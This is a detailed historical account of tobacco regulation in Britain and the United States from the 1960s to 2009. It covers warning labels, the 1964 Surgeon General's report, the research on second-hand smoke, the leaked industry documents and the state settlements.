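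Labour came to power in 1964 and took cigarette advertisements off television in August 1965, more than five years before the United States did. The minister responsible for broadcasting already had the power to keep material off commercial television, so no new law was needed. Tobacco companies had spent almost £7 million on television advertising the year before. John Player, a cigarette maker owned by Imperial, responded by sponsoring sport, and from 1969 it paid for a Sunday cricket league that the BBC televised. The company's papers describe the sponsorship as an "insurance premium" against further restrictions. In 1976 the league gave the Player name 96 hours on television.

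Kenneth Robinson, the next health minister to seek further action, wanted to end the gift coupons that companies put in cigarette packets. According to ASH's *Key dates in tobacco regulation*, the companies refused in 1966, and Robinson promised legislation in 1967. His cabinet colleague Richard Crossman stopped the bill in 1968 because he thought such bans would make the government "intensely unpopular" before an election. A minister from the Board of Trade, the department with the closest links to the industry, was among those who argued against Crossman.

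In 1971, after a second report from the Royal College, the Conservative minister Sir Keith Joseph planned a bill too, but his colleagues gave it only moderate support. He negotiated with the companies instead and announced the result on 16 March. Each packet would carry the words "Smoking can damage your health", under a heading that attributed the warning to the government. According to Hansard (1971), the record of Parliament, Joseph told MPs that the companies would start printing at once if he could assure them that no different rules would follow. The agreement, which he published in Hansard (1971) on 29 April, also records that he did not expect to impose further requirements on the manufacturers before the end of 1972. If he wanted more at any time, he would first discuss a voluntary arrangement with them.

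Joseph had a reasonable case, since nearly all packets would carry the warning by the end of the year and a law would take longer. But he also used this point against the Conservative MP Sir Gerald Nabarro, whose bill would have made warnings compulsory. Joseph said Nabarro would delay the warnings if he persisted. The Labour MP Laurie Pavitt replied that the manufacturers already printed warnings on the packets they exported to the United States. He added that Robinson's 1966 agreement with the companies had broken down after six months, when competition between brands became too expensive. The British Medical Association wanted a legal duty to print warnings. Nabarro's bill ran out of time on 7 May, after almost eight hours of debate, and he accused MPs from tobacco-making constituencies of deliberate delay (Hansard, 1971).

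*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based company, as showing that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. They promoted them to keep out compulsory rules and to gain credibility with governments. The document was written 18 years after Joseph's agreement, so it is weak evidence of what the companies wanted in 1971. A memo from a 1969 meeting that Todd attended in Hamburg is closer in time. According to *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, the West German manufacturers were willing to give up television advertising if pressure for a law became too great.

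Warnings became a legal requirement in Britain only in 1991, because of a European directive that the British government had opposed.

### How much of the delay did the industry cause?

Pollock called his history of these years *Denial and Delay* (1999). In his view, the evidence was good enough early on, and ministers and officials knew it but chose only to appear to act. Berridge objects that this reduces the history to heroes and villains and assumes that politicians ignored settled science. She argues that the science was still unsettled, and that ministers had to weigh it against revenue, elections, pollution and an old idea of what public health was for. She also points out that in 1962 the government called in the tobacco companies only after it had made its main decisions.

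Pollock and Berridge disagree more about how to judge the facts than about the facts themselves. Pollock also says that people at the time found the statistical findings incredible and set tight limits on the proper role of government. Berridge also quotes Hawton's letter about keeping quiet.

Berridge's account works better for the years before 1957, when many doctors shared the chief medical officer's doubts, than for the four years that followed. By then the government had told Parliament that it accepted the causal link, so scientific uncertainty cannot explain why it spent almost nothing on informing smokers. Political considerations can, and Berridge documents them thoroughly, but a minister who accepts that a product kills people and hopes they will not stop buying it deserves some of Pollock's criticism.

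Neither history shows that the companies caused most of the delay. Crossman worried about voters, Macmillan about the budget and Butler about the limits of the state, and they didn't need prompting from tobacco companies to have these concerns. But officials sometimes protected the industry without being asked. When the body that controlled poster sites banned a poster in which cigarette smoke curled into the word "cancer", the Ministry declined to get involved. The Ministry's representative had warned the poster's makers that "the tobacco people" might object.

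Britain therefore shows that a government can delay for many years without a public campaign of doubt. It does not show that the American campaign made no difference, because the British companies were not a control group. They paid for research, submitted their own statistics, hired Fisher as an adviser and published replies to the main official reports. They exchanged ideas with the Americans and set up their own research committee in 1956. They may have had less need to persuade the public because Maxwell and Imperial's managers could put their case directly to ministers.

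## The 1964 Surgeon General's report and the first US laws

On 11 January 1964, ten scientists appointed by Surgeon General Luther Terry reported that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. Terry's predecessor, Burney, had accepted much the same conclusion in 1957, and most of the evidence was already in print. Burney's statements led to no legislation, but a federal law followed the committee's report within 19 months.

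### Choosing the committee

In June 1961 four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking. They wanted a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals", according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The administration hesitated, saying that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer smoking caused. In May 1962, two months after the British doctors' report, a journalist raised the subject at Kennedy's press conference, and two weeks later Surgeon General Luther Terry announced a committee. Parascandola and colleagues note that campaigners saw the committee as another delaying tactic. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the Public Health Service had already reached a conclusion about smoking.

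Terry invited nine organisations to suggest members. The organisations included medical charities, the Tobacco Institute and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Any of them could strike a name off the list without giving a reason, according to the report's *Introduction*. Terry also ruled out anyone who had taken a public position on smoking.

LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber (2024) wrote *Clearing the Air* as insiders. Two of them sat on the committee, and the third worked for it as a teenager. They report that the candidate list had 155 names and that only five were removed, none at the request of the tobacco representatives. Peter Hamill, the medical coordinator, picked the ten members. He wrote that he deliberately chose two men whom the industry's research body had first recommended.

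The neutrality rule kept out the people who knew the subject best, such as Hammond and Wynder. David Rutstein of Harvard complained that the government seemed to want "a popularity contest". Terry's executive director, Herman Kraybill, lost his post before the first meeting because he told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests that tobacco is a health hazard". Nobody replaced him, and Hamill did both jobs for nine months, until exhaustion and three ruptured discs forced him to take medical leave.

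Rutstein's worry was reasonable, because a determined industry could have used its veto to remove every capable epidemiologist. But once the companies had accepted the list, they could hardly call the committee biased. An exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society shows that LIFE magazine told its readers the tobacco industry had approved the appointments. It probably also helped that half the members smoked. According to Time's January 1964 article *Smoking*, three smoked cigarettes, one cigars and one a pipe.

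### Seven thousand papers and five criteria

The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health is usually said to have reviewed more than 7,000 papers. That figure seems to combine two bibliographies described in the committee's *Conduct of the Study*, a monograph covering more than 6,000 articles and a National Library of Medicine list of about 1,100 newer titles. The tobacco industry had helped pay for the monograph, and most of the consultants who examined it thought its conclusions were biased. The committee therefore used it only as a guide and assessed the older studies for itself.

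The members had help from 155 consultants and heard a presentation from the tobacco companies. They met nine times in 13 months. When officials tried to shorten the timetable in May 1963, the members threatened to resign together at a press conference.

In *Criteria for Judgment*, another chapter of the report, the committee explained how it decided whether an association was causal. It wrote that statistics could not prove causation, so the decision was "a matter of judgment". It listed five criteria and said that none was enough on its own.

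| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence on lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Different kinds of study give similar answers | All seven cohort studies and at least 28 of 29 case-control studies found the link |
| Strength | The relative risk is large | About 9 to 10 for average smokers, at least 20 for heavy smokers |
| Specificity | The exposure and the disease predict each other closely | The committee associated about 90 percent of male lung cancer with smoking |
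| Temporality | The exposure comes before the disease | Smokers started decades before they fell ill |
| Coherence | The link fits what else is known | Lung cancer rose after cigarette use did, and was commoner in men, who smoked more |

One chapter of the report counts all 29 case-control studies as positive, while another, *Summaries and Conclusions*, counts 28 and says that the exception was a study of women.

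Specificity was the weakest criterion. Critics argued that smoking was linked to so many diseases that something must be wrong with the studies. The committee answered that smoke contains many substances, which could easily cause more than one disease. Consistency had a weakness too, because a gene of the kind Fisher proposed would bias every study in the same direction. The committee relied mainly on the strength of the association to answer Fisher, using Cornfield's argument about hidden causes.

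Parascandola and colleagues tested how the committee used its criteria by comparing its conclusions on four cancers. They pooled the case-control studies, which the committee had not done.

| Cancer | Pooled odds ratio, case-control studies | Death rate of smokers relative to non-smokers, cohort studies | Verdict in 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.4 | 10.8 | Cause, in men |
| Larynx | 4.5 | 5.4 | Cause, in men |
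| Oesophagus | 2.4 | 3.4 | Not enough evidence |
| Bladder | 2.3 | 1.9 | Not enough evidence |

Of the committee's criteria for causation, strength and coherence seem to have mattered most. The committee discussed temporality and specificity only for lung cancer, and it did not accept smoking as a cause of any cancer with a pooled odds ratio below 3. Applying the criteria took judgment, so two committees could apply them differently.

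Researchers have since clearly linked all four cancers to smoking, so the committee raised no false alarm about these four but missed two real harms. The 1982 Surgeon General's report accepted smoking as a cause of oesophageal cancer, but still not of bladder cancer. The committee's demanding standard made its lung cancer finding very hard to attack, but it delayed acceptance of the weaker associations.

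In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's collaborator, published nine considerations, adding dose-response, plausibility, experiment and analogy to the committee's five. The committee had already counted dose-response and plausibility as part of coherence, so the lists are more similar than their lengths suggest. All nine appear in *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 2004 report.

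### What the report changed

Burney had published his statements in medical journals and sent them to state health officers and the American Medical Association. He told Congress in 1957 that the government should not "put stickers on cigarettes". Terry released his committee's report on a Saturday, when the stock market was closed and the Sunday papers had space to fill. About 200 reporters had an hour to read it before they could ask questions, and they could not leave until the session ended. CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) attributes the report's authority partly to this staging and to the openness of the committee's method.

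Cigarette consumption fell by 15 percent in the next three months, according to the foreword to *Clearing the Air*, but by only 5 percent over the whole of 1964. The report is the most likely explanation for such a sudden drop, since consumption had risen every year for almost a decade. The partial recovery suggests that many people tried to quit but could not.

Many others remained unconvinced. In a 1966 Harris poll, 40 percent of Americans called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, 27 percent called it a minor cause and a third were unsure. In a government survey the same year, more than six in ten smokers thought the link with cancer was unproven because it was based only on statistics. The published studies had apparently changed doctors' habits before the committee reported, as the share of doctors who smoked fell from 60 percent in 1949 to 30 percent by 1964.

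The committee concluded that smoking was a serious enough hazard to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but did not say what that action should be. Terry had planned a second phase, in which people with different expertise would recommend measures, but it never fully happened. Keeping policy out of the first phase protected the scientists from the charge that they were campaigning. It also left politicians without an authoritative list of remedies, whereas the British doctors had given their ministers seven proposals.

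### The 1965 Act and pre-emption

The FTC tried to fill this gap. It had taken legal action against each major cigarette company in the 1940s over health claims in their advertisements, and it had asked the Public Health Service for guidance on tobacco labelling before Terry set up his committee. In 1964 it adopted a rule that would have required companies to state, on every packet and in every advertisement, that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases.

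Congress acted before the rule took effect. The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965), which became law on 27 July, required a different message on the packet: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The message did not mention cancer or death, and the word "may" made the danger sound uncertain, even though a committee had declared eighteen months earlier that smoking causes lung cancer.

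The 1965 Act required no warning in advertisements and stopped the FTC from ordering one for about four years. It also prevented states and cities from requiring any other health message on the packet. This is called pre-emption, in which a higher-level law stops states or cities from making stricter rules of their own. A federal law can instead set a minimum and let states add to it.

It is reasonable to argue for pre-emption because it lets a company print one packet for all fifty states, and because customers might find different warnings confusing. But if the national rule is weak, no state can try a stronger one, and nobody finds out whether it would work better.

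Observers at the time thought the tobacco industry had accepted the warning label in exchange for a halt to further regulation. Later historians, whose work the CDC reviews, found that the industry had used its government connections to obtain a weak bill and a weak warning. The 1964 report led directly to both the FTC's rule and the bill, but the industry did much to decide what the law required.

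The law was weak because of federal officials' views as well as the industry's influence. Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, had said in 1962 that it was not the federal government's role to tell citizens to stop smoking. Federal health officials rejected proposals to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, calling them impractical and unacceptable to the public. Most officials thought a label was suitable because it would inform smokers and leave the decision to them.

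Information about cigarettes could also mislead smokers. From 1966 the FTC let companies advertise tar and nicotine levels, and in 1968 a government office advised smokers who did not want to quit to choose cigarettes with less of both. In the 1970s, companies used words such as "light" and "mild" to suggest that their cigarettes were safer.

### Anti-smoking messages and the broadcast ban

The next measure came from the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial public issues. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that the doctrine covered cigarette advertisements. Stations that carried them then had to broadcast messages against smoking too, and the courts upheld the decision. The three major networks showed 1,300 such messages in 1968, in free airtime worth tens of millions of dollars.

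Cigarette consumption fell every year from 1967 to 1970. Congress then passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 1971. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry anti-smoking messages to counter the advertisements, and consumption rose again.

| Step | What consumption did next | Why the cause is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
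| January 1964: committee's report | Fell 15% in three months and 5% over the year | The report and the press coverage arrived together |
| 1966: label on packets | No fall until 1967 | The anti-smoking messages began the following year |
| 1967–70: anti-smoking messages | Fell from 4,197 to 3,969 cigarettes per adult between 1966 and 1970, or about 5% | Labels and news about health continued throughout |
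| 1971: broadcast advertising ban | Rose, then fell every year after 1973 | The ban removed advertisements and anti-smoking messages together |

These are national totals with no comparison group, so changes in prices or incomes could explain part of any rise or fall. Together, the rows are stronger evidence that the anti-smoking messages worked than any one row is, because consumption fell while the messages were on air and rose when they stopped. The ban may have kept some people from starting to smoke while the loss of the messages made others slower to quit, so this pattern does not show that television advertising was harmless.

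The industry had several reasons to accept the ban. It got rid of the free messages, which seem to have been hurting sales. A company that stopped advertising on its own would have lost customers to its rivals, but the ban applied to all of them at once. The companies could also spend the money elsewhere. The five major companies increased their magazine advertising from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976.

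The move to print may have affected what people read about smoking. Major magazines in one sample cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65 percent in the years after the ban. Another study found that magazines with an average amount of cigarette advertising were 38 percent less likely to cover the subject than magazines with none. Editors may have feared losing advertisers, but magazines that attracted cigarette advertisements may also have had readers less interested in health.

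### What warning labels do

The 1966 label was the world's first health warning on cigarettes. Its effect is impossible to isolate, but researchers have learned more from later labels. In *The contentious history of cigarette warning labels*, a 2024 Knowable Magazine interview, health communication researcher Lucy Popova describes two kinds of evidence.

In laboratory experiments, researchers randomly assign smokers to see different warnings, so differences between the groups are probably due to the warnings. These experiments cannot show whether people smoke less in ordinary life. Other researchers compare countries that strengthened their labels, such as Canada, with countries that did not, such as the United States. Most of these comparisons find that large or graphic warnings make smokers think more about the harm and try to quit, though some find no effect. Governments often raise taxes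 and restrict smoking in public at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the labels contributed.

Warnings also lose their force as people get used to them, so the World Health Organization recommends rotating them. The United States has not changed the text on its packets since 1984. Congress ordered picture warnings in 2009, and tobacco companies challenged them in court. An appeals court upheld a revised set in March 2024, but other legal claims were still pending. This evidence gives little reason to expect one small, vaguely worded sentence on the side of a packet to have a large effect.

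### How the label protected the companies

Cigarette companies also used the label as a defense in court. Rose Cipollone started smoking at 16, developed lung cancer and sued three cigarette companies in 1983, the year before she died. She argued, among other things, that they had failed to warn her properly. The companies replied that they had printed the warning the law required, and that the federal law overrode claims that they should have given more warning.

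They also said that she had known the risks and chosen to smoke, and that she, "not the nicotine", was in control. The 1964 committee had classed smoking as a habituation, not an addiction, partly because scientists did not yet understand nicotine well. By the time of the trial, her lawyer, Marc Edell, could use the companies' own documents to argue that she had been addicted.

In 1988 the jury found Cipollone 80 percent responsible for her illness. It held only one company, Liggett, liable, because she had smoked its cigarettes before the labels appeared in 1966. The jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1990.

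In its 1992 pre-emption ruling, *Cipollone v. Liggett*, the Supreme Court held that the 1965 Act did not block lawsuits for damages. But the 1969 Act, which also banned broadcast advertising, had replaced the earlier wording with a broader ban on state requirements "based on smoking and health" for advertising and promotion. Four justices read this as blocking claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertisements after 1969. Two more would have blocked every claim, and the other three would have blocked none. The 1969 Act, which Congress had presented as protection for smokers, therefore also shielded the companies from some smokers' claims.

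The protection was partial, because smokers could still sue over broken promises, deliberate lies and conspiracy to hide the danger. To win on those grounds, they needed to show what the companies had known, and Edell had already obtained about 300,000 pages of internal documents.

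## Second-hand smoke, leaked papers and the courts, 1981 to 2009

By 1980 American cigarette companies were successfully defending themselves in court and in Congress by arguing that smokers knew the risks, which were printed on the packet, and chose to smoke anyway. This defence weakened when researchers found that tobacco smoke also harmed people who had not chosen to smoke, and when the companies' own papers became public and showed what their staff had known.

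### Hirayama's study of Japanese wives

In 1965, Takeshi Hirayama, an epidemiologist at Japan's National Cancer Centre, began following 265,118 adults in six prefectures. His interviewers asked husbands and wives about their habits separately, so he could group non-smoking wives by how much their husbands smoked and count the lung cancer deaths in each group. His *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (1981) covered 91,540 such women, all at least 40 when they joined, over 14 years.

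| Husband's smoking | Wives who died of lung cancer | Adjusted deaths per 100,000 wives a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never or occasionally | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Formerly, or 1 to 19 a day | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

Chance alone would produce a trend this strong about one time in a thousand. A husband's drinking did not significantly change his wife's risk of lung cancer, and his smoking did not significantly change her risk of stomach or cervical cancer. If smokers' homes were less healthy in general, more of these links would probably have appeared. But the absolute risk was low, at about one extra lung cancer death a year for every 10,600 wives of heavy smokers.

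The most serious objection was that some of the wives might have smoked in secret. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so hidden smoking would have been more common among smokers' wives and could have created a false link. Women in Hirayama's study who admitted smoking had about 3.8 times the lung cancer risk of those who did not. If second-hand smoke were harmless, and a share *m* of the heavy smokers' wives but none of the non-smokers' wives smoked secretly, the heavy smokers' wives would have 1 + 2.8*m* times the risk of the non-smokers' wives. To produce the observed ratio of 2.08, *m* would have to be 39 percent, in a country where about 15 percent of women smoked.

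Hidden smoking is therefore a poor explanation for Hirayama's result. It is a more plausible explanation for a relative risk of 1.28, because only 10 percent of the wives would have to be secret smokers. Later studies mostly found risks of about that size. *Passive smoking*, a 1986 editorial, put the increase in risk at 20 to 50 percent and warned that errors in the data could have made it look too large or too small. Akiba and Kinjo (2020), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, cite a pooled relative risk of 1.28 from nine Japanese studies, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.48.

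Some researchers found weaker evidence of harm. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), an epidemiologist recalls seeing no clear link in early data, but drawing no conclusion because there were few cases and any effect would be small. *Lung cancer in never-smoking females*, a recent review, describes an American study of 76,304 women that found no significant overall increase in lung cancer risk from second-hand smoke. Women who had lived with a smoker for at least 30 years had a 61 percent higher risk, but this result was borderline, with a confidence interval for the relative risk of 1.00 (no effect) to 2.58. The evidence as a whole favours a real but small increase in risk.

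### The official reports of 1986 and 1993

By 1986 researchers had published 13 studies of second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Eleven found a higher risk among exposed people, and six of those results were statistically significant. The Surgeon General's report that year concluded in its *Introduction, Overview, and Summary and Conclusions* (1986) that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers.

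The 1964 committee accepted no cancer with a pooled odds ratio below 3, so it would probably not have accepted this one. But the 1986 panel already knew that tobacco smoke caused lung cancer, and had to decide whether a smaller dose could do it too. The panel estimated the risk from how much nicotine non-smokers absorbed, and the estimate was close to what the studies had found. It also pointed out that almost everyone breathed some smoke, so the studies compared more exposed people with less exposed people, which tends to hide part of the effect.

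The 1986 report did not estimate the number of deaths, but the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal pollution regulator, later did. EPA (1993) classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers to it. It also attributed 150,000 to 300,000 cases a year of bronchitis, pneumonia and similar infections in children under 18 months to their parents' smoke.

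*Setting the Record Straight* (1994), the agency's reply to its critics, reported that 24 of 30 studies had found a higher risk among women whose husbands smoked, and that the increase was statistically significant in nine. The agency calculated that chance would produce nine significant results less than once in 10,000 times. But Fisher's complaint about repeated studies applied here too, since women hiding their own smoking would bias every study in the same direction. The agency's better evidence was that risk rose with exposure in all 14 studies that tested for such a trend.

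Critics also accused the agency of lowering its standard of proof. Researchers usually report a 95 percent confidence interval, but the agency used 90 percent for lung cancer. A 90 percent interval is narrower, so it excludes a relative risk of 1 more easily. The agency replied that the usual test allows for the possibility that a substance prevents disease, and that nobody had reason to think smoke prevented lung cancer. It had used the same interval for radon and other carcinogens. The choice was reasonable, but it gave opponents an argument that was easy to explain to a judge.

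Tobacco companies sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in June 1993. An R. J. Reynolds lawyer said the agency had "put politics over science", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Sue EPA Over Secondhand Smoke Finding* (1993). In July 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, annulled the lung cancer chapters of the agency's report on second-hand smoke. He found that the agency had illegally left industry representatives off an advisory committee and had "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun". The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact* noted that scientists with no ties to the industry had also criticised the agency's standard of proof. Osteen had not always sided with the companies. In 1997 he ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate cigarettes.

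An appeals court threw out Osteen's decision in December 2002. Widener (2002), in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA*, wrote for all three judges that the assessment had no legal force, so no court could review it. The assessment survived, but the judges did not say whether its science was right, so people who cite either ruling as proof that the agency was right or wrong are mistaken.

### The industry's response

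In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, warned the Tobacco Institute that concern about passive smoking was "the most dangerous development" the industry had faced. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the firm advised developing and publicising credible medical evidence that second-hand smoke was harmless.

The companies first attacked Hirayama's study. They commissioned a critique from Nathan Mantel, a respected statistician, and ran advertisements that reached an estimated 80 percent of Americans. Mantel said Hirayama had misapplied a statistical method that Mantel had devised. The objection was fair to raise because Hirayama's paper was so brief, but Hirayama's fuller figures, published in Japan, confirmed his result. Ong and Glantz, who study the tobacco industry, report in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* that a 1981 Brown and Williamson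 memo recorded the view that Hirayama was correct and that the Tobacco Institute knew it.

The companies then paid for their own study in Japan, to show that many women there lied about smoking. Hong and Bero (2002) traced it through internal documents in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*. One Philip Morris scientist suggested paying through an industry research centre to "hide" the companies' involvement. Christopher Proctor, a tobacco industry scientist, supervised the work, but his name did not appear on the paper. Peter Lee, a paid consultant, published it as sole author in 1995 and included a line acknowledging money from tobacco companies.

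Eiji Yano, the Japanese scientist who ran the fieldwork, wrote in *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited* that he had known who was paying, but that Proctor had promised to respect the results. Lee compared the women's answers with a urine test and reported that 28 of the 318 who said they did not smoke, or 9 percent, were smokers. He left out that the same test classed 8 of 78 admitted smokers as non-smokers, which suggested that the test was unreliable. Even if the 9 percent figure were accurate, it would be far below the 39 percent needed to explain Hirayama's result. Yano also accused anti-smoking campaigners of trying to intimidate scientists.

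*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) reports that Philip Morris delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, using what the company called a "sand in the gears" strategy. Some of the industry's objections were valid, and Bero says that the agency improved the report because of them. Other tactics are harder to defend. After the journal *Circulation* published an estimate that second-hand smoke killed 37,000 Americans a year through heart disease, it received and printed three critical letters. The industry had generated all three, but only one disclosed this.

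In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking to see how closely their conclusions were related to any author's ties to the tobacco industry, such as research funding.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

In Barnes and Bero's study, authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to call passive smoking harmless. Differences in the articles' quality, topic and date did not explain this gap. The adjusted odds ratio was 88, but the outcome was too common for this to approximate the relative risk.

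The finding does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the link. Ten reviews without known industry ties also found no harm, so some of the doubt was probably sincere. But a reader who counted reviews would have seen 39 that found no harm and 67 that did not, and taken this for a lively scientific dispute. Without the industry-linked authors, the count would have been 10 against 65. Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on the research between 1981 and 1994, 62 percent concluded that it was controversial.

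### Why a smaller risk had a larger political effect

The Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of 3,000 deaths from second-hand smoke was less than 3 percent of the roughly 115,000 lung cancer deaths that the Surgeon General had attributed to active smoking in 1986. Yet no government had responded to those 115,000 deaths by restricting where people could smoke.

The main reason is that the argument from personal choice did not apply to second-hand smoke. Butler in Britain and Celebrezze in the United States had both doubted that government should interfere with what adults chose to do to themselves. A waitress who breathed her customers' smoke had not chosen to, and even people who dislike government interference usually accept laws against harming others.

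Bans also had unusually many supporters. Most adults did not smoke, and many of them disliked the smell and the stinging eyes whatever they thought of the cancer statistics. They noticed the benefit on the day a ban began, whereas the benefit of a cigarette tax might take decades to appear. The evidence on children, which the industry did not dispute in its publicity, also helped the case for bans.

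Some laws came before the evidence on cancer, such as Minnesota's 1975 requirement for no-smoking areas in many public places. The 1986 report found that separating smokers from non-smokers in the same air space reduced exposure but did not eliminate it, which made such areas look inadequate. It also found that city and state laws were working with little trouble or expense, and that many employers were restricting smoking voluntarily.

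The federal government did little to require smoking bans, although Congress ended smoking on domestic flights between 1988 and 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency had no power to regulate smoking. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, proposed a rule on smoking in 1994 and withdrew it in 2001. R. J. Reynolds had started and largely controlled a study of smoke exposure in 16 cities to block such a rule, according to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*.

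Smoking bans spread from town to town. Tobacco companies could lobby Congress efficiently, but they could not easily send someone to every city council. When restaurants in one town survived a ban, the next town also had evidence that its own could. The companies pressed state legislatures to pass weak laws with pre-emption clauses, which stopped cities from passing stricter ones. California banned smoking in most workplaces in 1995 and in bars in 1998. At the end of 2000 no state had a complete ban covering workplaces, restaurants and bars, but by the end of 2010, 25 did.

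*Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, by the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, describes the federal assessment as setting off a wave of local and state laws. The assessment probably sped up a trend that the 1986 report had already described.

### The hearing, the leak and the whistleblower

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Each said he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Because they had testified only to their beliefs, perjury would have been hard to prove, and prosecutors never charged any of them. But photographs of the seven with raised hands became a lasting embarrassment, because evidence against them appeared within weeks.

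The leak came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for Brown and Williamson. He had secretly copied thousands of pages while sorting the company's papers in case smokers sued. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages from a sender who gave the name "Mr Butts". Brown and Williamson sued to get them back and lost. In July 1995 the university put the papers online and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a set of articles about them.

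Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote in July 1963 that "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Other papers showed that lawyers controlled research. In 1986 another company lawyer advised that its British parent should stop "producing information" abroad that could help people suing Brown and Williamson.

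Jeffrey Wigand was the company's head of research until it dismissed him in 1993. In November 1995 he testified in a Mississippi lawsuit that the chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine and that company lawyers had altered records of scientific meetings. CBS had recorded an interview with him but held it back for fear that the company would sue. It broadcast the interview in February 1996, after the *Wall Street Journal* printed his testimony.

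Brown and Williamson sued Wigand for breaking his confidentiality agreement and gave reporters a long file on his private life. The company had dismissed him, which gave him a motive to attack it, so his word alone would have been weak evidence. The documents made him much more believable because the company's own executives had written them long before he joined.

### Why the states succeeded where smokers had failed

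In the forty years to 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against tobacco companies. Only two won, including Cipollone's, and both lost on appeal.

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had paid to treat smokers. More than 40 states eventually brought similar suits. The companies could not argue that a state, like an individual smoker, had chosen to smoke. They also could not exhaust a state's savings as they could an individual plaintiff's, especially when private lawyers did much of the work for a share of any award. The states' lawyers could also show juries the leaked papers.

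The economist Kip Viscusi calculated that smokers save governments money overall, because many die before they draw much in pensions or need long nursing care. This gave the companies a serious argument, but an awkward one to make to a jury. Some judges also dismissed parts of the states' claims. The states succeeded without winning a verdict, because the companies faced more than 40 trials, any one of which might have ruined them.

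In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and agreed to hand over documents. That June the other companies accepted a national deal that needed an act of Congress. Congress rejected it in 1998, along with a tougher bill from Senator John McCain. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for more than $35 billion, and in November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement.

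| | Rejected deal of 1997 | Settlement of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | About $206 billion |
| Regulation by the FDA | Yes | No |
| Protection from smokers' lawsuits | No class actions or punitive damages | None |

The companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and public transport, and not to aim their marketing at young people. They also agreed to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had grown out of the 1950s campaign, and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had paid for studies of second-hand smoke. They had to publish the documents they had disclosed in the lawsuits, and much of what historians know about the industry comes from these papers.

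The settlement disappointed many health campaigners. It did not require states to spend the money on preventing smoking, and most spent little of it that way. The payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so a state that persuades people to quit loses income. States also passed laws that made smaller companies set aside similar sums, which protected the large companies from cheaper competitors. But the large companies raised the price of a packet by 45 cents as soon as they signed, and higher prices reduce smoking. The increase may well have saved more lives than the advertising limits.

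### The 2006 ruling and the 2009 Act

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Her opinion ran to more than 1,600 pages and covered the diseases smoking causes, addiction, "light" cigarettes, marketing to young people and second-hand smoke.

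Kessler could not order the companies to give up the $280 billion of past profits the government had asked for, because an appeals court had already held that the law allowed judges only to prevent future violations. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the corrections began appearing in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

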